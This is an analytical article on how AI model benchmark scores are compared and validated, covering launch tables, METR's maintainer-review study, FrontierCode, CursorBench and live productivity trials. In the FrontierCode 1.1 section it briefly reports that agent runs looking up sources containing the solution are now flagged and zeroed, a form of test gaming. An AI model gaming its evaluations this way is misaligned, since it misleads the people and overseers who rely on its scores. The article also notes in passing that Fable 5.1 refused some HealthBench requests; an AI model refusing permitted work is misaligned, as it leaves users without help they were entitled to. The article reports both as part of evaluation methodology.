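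On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the scores are even further apart. Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7%. Meta's table does not explain the difference. Marie suggests that the companies used one or more of different versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules, but could not establish which.

Combining the tables probably puts Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra in the wrong order on AutomationBench. Muse Spark scored 49.6% in Meta's table, 8 points more than Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's. But two older models, Sol and Opus 5, appear in both tables. Muse Spark scored between them in Meta's table, and they scored 18.1% and 26.9% in OpenAI's. If the order is the same under OpenAI's protocol, Muse Spark would score between those two figures, at least 14 points behind Astra. This estimate is rough because a change of protocol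 can affect some models more than others.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that separate sources can agree. Google's table gives Opus 5 51.8%, a score from the official leaderboard, and Anthropic's gives 52.3%.

### How an accurate table can mislead

A company can make its new model look better than its rivals by testing them under different conditions, even if every published score is correct. It may try many configurations of its new model and then run it in the newest harness at the highest effort level, while the rivals' scores come from older runs, lower effort levels or other people's tests.

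The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's table is an extreme example, since it puts Astra's 99.9%, achieved with retained reasoning and compaction, next to rivals' scores from the Standard harness. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message that asked for clean code and no unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise this message for the test and that the message resembles one in Codex, so customers get something similar. Even with the message, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks, slightly below Opus 5 and Fable 5.

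A turn limit can have the same effect as a better prompt. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser, on which Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers would not have, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The table shows only the 5.5%, which makes Astra's score about seven times Sol's, while the 11.5% would make it a little over three times.

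Developers also choose which models and tests to include. On DeepSWE, Muse Spark 1.3 comes first in Meta's table and Astra comes first in OpenAI's, because neither table includes the other company's new model. These omissions may not be deliberate, since the launches were only a day apart. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on all seven benchmarks in Anthropic's launch table, but the table left out DeepSWE, on which Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5.

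OpenAI's table includes some results that don't favour its own model, Astra. On an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra trailed all three Claude models in the table by more than 6 points.

### Why companies quote each other's scores

Marie argues that using a rival's published results can be better than retesting its model, provided the source is clear and the protocol is the same. A company knows how to get the best from its own model, whereas a competitor may misuse an unfamiliar API or choose settings that do not suit the model. A competitor also benefits when a rival's model scores low, so readers would have reason to distrust its reproduction.

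Running new tests is also expensive. In June, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reported that Fable 5 at maximum effort cost an average of $21.63 per task, or about $2,400 for one run of all 113 tasks. A company that wanted several runs of five rival models on a dozen benchmarks could easily spend hundreds of thousands of dollars. Unless Anthropic gave it early access, OpenAI also had only two days between the two launches to test Fable 5.1.

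Some companies have rules that make it harder to understate a rival's score, but these rules do not put the models under the same protocol. For an earlier model, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* set out a rule of using the more favourable of the rival's own score and Meta's reproduction. Choosing the higher score can even overstate a rival if that score comes from an easier version of the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, from February 2026, used rivals' self-reported scores by default, at their maximum reasoning settings where available.

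Sometimes a company runs the rival models itself. OpenAI tested three Claude models on HealthBench Professional with the benchmark's intended grading procedure, which made the grading consistent. However, when Fable 5.1 refused a request, Opus 5 answered instead, so Fable 5.1's score includes some of Opus 5's answers.

A public leaderboard avoids some of these problems because one organisation tests every model the same way. It can still disadvantage a model if the shared harness leaves out features the model normally uses, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

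### Scores that changed after the launch

Copied scores can also go out of date. Marie noticed that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeated four scores from Anthropic's table in the same order, followed by Google's score for Gemini. OpenAI later changed two of the four. Between 5 and 10 September, it also changed a score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test.

| Benchmark | Model | Earlier score | Later score |
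|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 90.2% |

All three changes raised a competitor's score, but Astra remained at the top of the row each time. The FrontierMath Tier 4 scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, so that correction probably represents one more solved problem. It still moved Fable 5 ahead of its successor, Fable 5.1, which stayed at 87.8%.

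*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 September that OpenAI had revised five metrics since the launch. The two Terminal-Bench changes may be among those five, but the FrontierMath change may have come later. OpenAI doesn't mention any of these three changes in its footnotes, so people who copied the table on launch day can't easily tell that some of their figures are out of date.

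### How small a gap can be

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's experiment with resource limits on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives some idea of how much a score can change when the model stays the same, which helps in judging whether a lead of that size is meaningful. Anthropic began the experiment after noticing that its own scores did not match the public leaderboard and that crashes were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

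Anthropic's memory settings caused the crashes. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The public leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

Across the six settings Anthropic compared, the score rose by about 6 points as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. From the setting with three times the recommended resources to the one with no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain.

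Few evaluators would choose either extreme. The score varied by just under 2 points across the moderate settings, and Anthropic puts ordinary statistical uncertainty at another 1 to 2 points. It therefore advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points when the set-ups may differ. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this. It recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days.

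By that standard, the three highest DeepSWE scores among the new models are too close to rank. They are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks out of 113. But Anthropic's threshold comes from a different test, and memory may matter less on DeepSWE, as was the case on SWE-bench.

DeepSWE's own error ranges are a better guide, and they give reason for more caution. In June, the leaderboard listed Fable 5 at 70% plus or minus 4 points and GPT-5.5 at 67% plus or minus 6. If two models each have an independent margin of 4 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 5.7. The 1.7-point gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is well within that margin. The 6.3-point gap between Gemini and Fable 5.1 is just outside it, so that gap is probably not luck alone, but a different harness or Anthropic's safeguards could have caused it. GPT-5.5's score fell from 70% on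 the first version of DeepSWE to 67% on version 1.1, for which Datacurve had updated the set-up and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. That 3-point drop is larger than the gap between first and third place in September.

The launch prices differ much more than the scores. A million output tokens cost $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* warns that its model may use more tokens at higher effort levels, so the cost per task may differ by less than the price per token. Even so, Gemini would have to use about 13 times as many output tokens as Astra for its output to cost as much.

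## From passing tests to merged code: METR's maintainer study

The coding scores in launch tables come mostly from automatic tests, which check what a program does. Maintainers of a software project also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the code. In March 2026, METR measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers from the projects whether they would accept patches that the benchmark had marked correct. The tasks and patches stayed the same, so only the scoring rule changed.

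Developers usually propose a change to an open-source project as a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the project or ask for changes. METR wanted to know whether a model that scores 60% on the benchmark could resolve 60% of a project's issues with changes that maintainers would merge.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500.

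The 296 AI patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. The 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and only one of those tasks had a valid patch that failed the tests. The sample is small, and OpenAI had found overly strict tests in about a tenth of the benchmark, but correcting for the rate METR observed hardly changes its results.

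Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issue was still open. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, but they could sometimes have guessed, because the human patches were already part of the projects and AI code has recognisable patterns. Each maintainer saw several patches for the same task, but never two in the same round. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

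For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR made allowances for the models by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which a project would normally require.

### The correction for strict reviewers

A maintainer may reject a patch that a colleague would have merged. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected rate of 50%. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

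On average, the five models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their corrected acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had patches accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The maintainers thus accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with almost seven in ten human patches.

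The correction assumes that reviewers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the correction overstates the share of good patches. For example, if reviewers accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, since 0.41 × 68% + 0.59 × 10% is about 34%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty, so the 24.2-point gap is less precise than those margins imply.

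On average, the reviewers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to a mergeable change, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or more. Many of the rejections therefore seem to reflect different views about finishing touches.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project. In the most serious cases, the patch did not properly fix the reported bug, even though it passed every test. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such functional errors, so the gap between passing tests and being merged is not only due to maintainers' stylistic preferences.

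The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not work. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7, but on many tasks that 3.7 had failed outright, it failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

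This affected the models' ranking. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, and Opus 4 had 60. METR also estimated time horizons, defined here as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
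| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. The figures are rough, because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. When a model's success rate declines only slowly with task length, a moderate drop in its overall success rate also produces a very large drop in its time horizon. The sevenfold difference in time horizon that METR highlights for Sonnet 4.5 therefore sounds more dramatic than the percentage-point gap in its success rate, though both come from the same reviews.

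### Is accepted work improving more slowly?

METR also fitted straight lines to the results by release date. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The table shows whether the two findings hold when METR divides the data differently, with standard errors after the ± sign. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster.

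| Data | Gap in points | Difference in growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All, corrected | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| All, uncorrected | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 ± 5.2 | 23.7 ± 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row. The difference in growth is much less stable, and in scikit-learn, acceptance even seems to have risen faster than test scores. GPT-5 strongly affects this difference because it came out near the end of the period and did poorly with the maintainers. In one analysis, METR left out GPT-5 and included only models that were the best on the benchmark at release, and the difference in growth fell by more than half.

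The uncorrected growth figure looks stronger than it is because the acceptance rate has less room to rise than the test score. If reviewers accept only 68% of good patches, a perfect model would score 100% on the tests but reach an acceptance rate of only 68%.

The pytest gap is about twice as large as the others, but a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches. That person may have been unusually strict, or the project's tests may miss more faults.

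### How far the result carries

METR concludes that people who take a benchmark score as the share of real issues a model can resolve will overestimate how useful the model is without further prompting or human feedback. It does not claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept, since better prompts might solve many of the quality problems. It also does not claim that it compared AI with people under equal conditions or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

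The lack of feedback probably matters most. A human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it, while the models had one attempt. METR therefore compared final versions of human patches with first drafts from the models. Requests for changes are also routine and often lead to a merge.

The maintainers' progress estimates show roughly how much feedback could help. If a patch counts as a success when it is more than 80% of the way to a mergeable change, the uncorrected gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 11 points of the gap therefore come from patches that were nearly ready, and a short round of comments might have been enough for many of them. The rest needed more work, even though the original human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

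The reviewers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. They knew the patches had passed a set of tests, but they could not run those tests or the usual style checks themselves, which may have made them more cautious. The same limitation applied to the human patches, so the correction should remove part of this effect.

All three projects are open-source tools with established conventions. A small company might accept a clumsy fix to an internal program even if scikit-learn's maintainers would reject a similar one, and a company with strict security rules might reject more fixes than these projects would. METR also expects that standards may change as agents write and review more code.

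The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The Decoder points out that much of the enthusiasm about AI coding at the time of the study was about later models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that study co-author Joel Becker said even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would close in 8 to 17 months, so the best models of late 2026 may well write code that maintainers would accept on tasks where Sonnet 4.5 only passed the tests.

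That would not make test scores a better guide to acceptance, because newer models also pass tests on longer tasks. Repeating the study on SWE-bench Verified would not settle the matter either, because models have now seen many of the original fixes in training and could reproduce code that maintainers have already merged. A fairer repetition would need new tasks.

### FrontierCode: acceptance as part of the score

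FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has such tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building it. Cognition had maintainers write down in advance what they would require, instead of asking them to review every patch. It can therefore grade any new model without recruiting reviewers again. The 150 tasks come from 36 projects, and more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task.

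Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover minor issues of style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share it meets of all the criteria. Cognition also publishes a pass rate, which is the share of patches that pass every blocker.

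Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour. The agent must often write its own tests too, and the grader runs them on the old code to confirm that they fail, since a test that passes before the fix has not detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model judges style, and another adapts the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified.

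One task requires the agent to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new destination. The task's author made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. A human contributor who made the same mistake would probably get a comment and correct it in a few minutes.

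In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets of tasks that Cognition reported: 51.8% on Extended (all 150 tasks), 34.3% on Main (the hardest 100) and 13.4% on Diamond (the hardest 50). Because each set contains the next, these averages imply scores of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50, provided its best score on each set came from the same reasoning effort. The 13.4% is accurate but covers only the tasks that Cognition selected as hardest.

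Blockers account for most of the lost points. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a 57.6% pass rate and a 53.8% score on Extended. Patches that cleared every blocker therefore earned about 93% of the available points on average. The choice of which faults count as blockers affects the score far more than the non-blocking criteria do.

Lu and colleagues report that their graders have an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, meaning they accept far fewer wrong solutions. Elsewhere in the same post, they describe the 81% as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

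Lu and colleagues also give no FrontierCode score for human patches, the baseline METR used, so it is unclear what an experienced contributor would score on a first attempt. The score might be well below 100%, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had merged. Cognition also says the reference solution differs from the merged change in 60% of FrontierCode 1.0 tasks. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether a result of 34% reflects weak models, very demanding criteria or both.

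### What changed in version 1.1

Cognition warned at the end of June that coming adjustments might slightly change the rankings. By 8 July it was publishing scores from version 1.1. According to the episode notes to Wilson (2026), *What I learned from cheating clankers*, version 1.1 includes "rubric changes". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it also distinguishes ordinary internet use from looking up sources that contain the solution, and a run flagged for looking up such sources scores zero. The results now cover only Main and Extended.

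Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that Opus 4.8's score on Main rose from 34.3% to 46.5%. In their table caption, they label these figures pass rates, which are usually a few points higher than scores, but the figures are in line with scores that Cognition published later.

The model was the same, so the 12-point rise came from the way Cognition tested or graded it. Giving some runs a zero cannot raise a score, so the changed criteria are the most likely cause, although a different harness could also have contributed. The standard of acceptance varied with the maintainer in METR's study, and in FrontierCode it varies with the version of the criteria. A team checking how often Opus 4.8 writes mergeable code would therefore have got quite different answers in June and July.

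The scores also come from different harnesses. Epoch AI notes that models run in Claude Code, Codex, Devin or mini-swe-agent, and that each model's score is from its best reasoning effort.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the ranking because it trains coding models and compares them with rivals on its own test. Its SWE-1.7, built on the open model Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, just behind GPT-5.5 at 43.0%. Cognition's training raised the base model's score by 12.2 points on FrontierCode, 8.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Pan and colleagues say that the company applied its principles of good software engineering first in FrontierCode and then in training, so a larger gain there is expected. That larger gain could mean that the model learned to write better code in general, or that it learned what scores well on this test.

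Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains over the base model, Kimi K3, of 4.5 to 5.8 points on four benchmarks, with no special advantage on FrontierCode. On FrontierCode version 2.0, SWE-2 fell 26 points, but Kimi K3 fell just as far, from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 kept its lead of about 6 points. This suggests that SWE-2's fall was not the result of tuning to the old tasks. Both versions follow Cognition's view of what makes code mergeable, so this comparison cannot show whether maintainers outside the project would prefer SWE-2's patches.

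## Checking a test against live use: CursorBench

A company that sells a coding tool can see what users do with the code, which METR's reviewers could not. Cursor, whose code editor offers models from many developers alongside its own, draws its benchmark CursorBench from real coding sessions. It reports that models rank in much the same order on the benchmark as in live use, but it has published far more about the benchmark than about the live results.

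### How Cursor builds the test

Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor finds tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task comes with a real request and a solution that an engineer kept. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training. AI agents grade the results, because a vague request can have several good solutions.

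CursorBench tasks require large code changes in response to short requests. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request has 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, descriptions are three to eight times as long and the median fix changes 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The agent has to find the cause in the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes another task that consists of an error report and the word "fix".

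Cursor runs the test in a fixed copy of the software its customers use and averages several passes. The choice of harness affects scores here too. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0% for its Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the model scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness.

Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months, and a model's score can rise or fall when it does. Version 4.1 changed some tasks and gave agents more time. Gemini 4 Argon's score at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%, while Sonnet 5.5's fell from 47.8% to 43.8%.

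Every CursorBench task starts from code that somebody kept, so the benchmark omits requests that produced no such code. Harvest, a benchmark that Meta built from its employees' requests to a coding assistant, omits them too. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta takes a request that led to merged code, removes that code from the current version of the company's software, and asks a model to write it again. Hidden tests check the result. Meta also leaves out conversations with more than one request, and jobs that tests cannot check, such as writing documentation. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. They might well do worse across all employee requests, since the sample favours those that an assistant has already helped to complete.

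### What Cursor gains

Cursor also trains its own models, the Composer series, and uses CursorBench to promote them. The table gives scores from March 2026, all measured in Cursor's harness.

| Model | CursorBench | Rank | SWE-bench Multilingual | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 1 | 76.8% | 1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 2 | 73.7% | 5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 3 | 74.8% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 4 | 75.8% | 2 |
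| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 6 | 73.8% | 4 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 7 | 65.9% | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7% | 8 | 66.9% | 7 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 9 | 56.9% | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 10 | 65.1% | 9 |

No model gains more places on CursorBench than Composer 2. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, and the extra training added 25.3 points on CursorBench but only 8.6 on the public test. Cursor trained the model in its own harness, on tasks meant to resemble its users' work, and tracked its CursorBench scores during training. A customer who works in Cursor may get the full benefit of that training. But as with Cognition's SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain is specific to the test.

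Composer 2.5 showed the same pattern. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but scored higher than both on CursorBench at default settings.

Cursor publishes unfavorable results for its own model. Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% on version 4.0 and ranked 73rd of 81 entries, though many of the models above it were newer and most appear several times at different effort levels. Other developers also use the scores. Anthropic advertised Claude Fable 5's 72.9% on CursorBench and called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model. Epoch AI copies its CursorBench scores from Cursor's leaderboard, so its page is not independent confirmation.

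### Five steps to validate a test

Jain claims that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's live measures more closely than public benchmarks do. The text of the post gives no correlation coefficient, does not name the live measures, and doesn't specify whether Cursor assigned users to models at random. A company that wanted to test such a claim properly could do it in five steps:

1. Sample the workload. Draw requests at random from everything users send, including the ones they gave up on, and record what share has to be left out because nobody can grade it.
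2. Fix the harness. Test the models in the software that customers will get, with the same tools and limits, and leave it unchanged until the comparison is over.
3. Score several models. Run each one several times.
4. Run a randomised live comparison. Assign users to models at random over the same weeks, and choose the main measure of success in advance.
5. Compare both the ranking and the level of success with the test's results.

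The live comparison is the most demanding step. If one model succeeds on 60% of requests and another on 62%, a company needs about 9,300 independent requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Requests from the same user tend to be alike, so in practice it needs more. Jha and colleagues add that such experiments take weeks and may give some users a worse tool in the meantime. A company can avoid that risk by running the new model without showing users its output, but then it doesn't learn how they would have reacted.

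### Live measures that mislead

The rate at which users accept suggestions is an imperfect measure of live performance, because accepting takes one key press and the user may delete the code a minute later. Suppose users accept 40% of one model's suggestions and soon delete half of those, while they accept 30% of another's and delete a fifth. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but users keep only 20% of its suggestions, compared with 24% of the second's.

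Microsoft therefore also measures how much accepted code users keep in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft teams, reports offline tests and randomised live comparisons for a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In one comparison, a new model and changes to the editor together reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but the reduction was not statistically significant once Microsoft corrected for testing many measures at once. The estimates for accepted code that users kept were negative and also not statistically significant.

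A change to the editor can affect dismissals of suggestions more than a new model does. Microsoft cut dismissals by 22.40% with the same model by not showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses merged pull requests, which seem like firmer evidence of useful work, to study a natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Because the ban applied to everyone, the results do not depend on which jobs people chose to give the stronger model. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

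The merge rate had little room to rise, so this result doesn't prove that the 11 points were worthless, although the paper's title makes it sound that way. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who later used it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. That is a much lower bar than the review by maintainers in METR's study. A better model could have saved these developers hours without changing the merge rate.

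Hua also counted merged pull requests per week, which have no such ceiling. After six model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is weak evidence of a gain, but it does not rule out a useful one.

### METR's trials with and without AI

Asking developers how much a tool helps them is no more reliable. In METR's 2025 trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*), 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when they could. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

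Those tools are long out of date, and the follow-up shows that the experiment has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

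METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. A company can compare two models more easily, since nobody has to give up AI.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on unreliable estimates. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR suspects this is too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

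### Comparing rankings and levels

Suppose a company has tested five models and then compared them in live use. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Test score | Live success | Test rank | Live rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 44% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 47% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55% | 38% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 50% | 41% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 45% | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

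Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

With only five models, even a correlation this high is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 16 of those orders give a correlation at least this far from zero, eight positive and eight negative. The p-value, which is the chance that a random order would do the same, is therefore about 0.13. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant.

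The average test score is 55%, but the average live success rate is 40%. The company could use the test's ranking to narrow down its choice of model, but if it used the scores to plan how many failures its staff would have to fix, it would plan for too few.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared live and offline rankings of 11 automated code review tools. The live measure was whether developers acted on a tool's comments, and the offline test used 50 pull requests with a list of issues compiled by experts. The two rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful, had a correlation of 0.69 (p = 0.019), but the 95% interval ran from 0.12 to 0.94. Rankings by F1, which combines precision with the share of issues found, did not agree, so the live data support the test's precision scores but not its F1 scores.

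One tool came tenth in live use and fifth in the offline test, largely because two-thirds of its live data came from an old version. Without that tool, the correlation rises to 0.78. In more than half of the live cases, nobody did anything after the review. The comments may have been useless, or the developer may never have read them, so the main analysis leaves these cases out.

Comparing only the top models weakens the correlation between two tests. The rankings on CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual have a correlation of 0.87 across the ten models in Cursor's table, but 0.60 among the five that score highest on CursorBench. The top four of these are within 3.1 points of each other on SWE-bench Multilingual, so a little luck or a small difference between the tests can reorder them, while only a huge error would put Composer 1 ahead of GPT-5.4.

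Adding weak models therefore makes a test look more valid without making it better at distinguishing the leading models. A company choosing between those models needs more tasks and more live data on them. The 0.87 also suggests that the public test already reproduces most of Cursor's ranking, and that the two rankings differ mainly on models near the top, including Cursor's own.

### What rankings can establish

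The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he points to ImageNet, the image-recognition test that drove much of the field's progress in the 2010s. When researchers later trained the main models of that period on a deliberately different set of noisy web images, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy changed, however, even between similar sets of images.

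Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Developers train them on different data, so one model may do better just because it has seen more material like the test. Zhang (2026), who works with Hardt, reports an average agreement between benchmarks of 0.52 on Kendall's τ, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average.

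*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) proposes giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. This compares the models' potential more fairly, but it is less useful to a buyer who will use the model as sold, because the preparation a model already has is a real advantage to that buyer.

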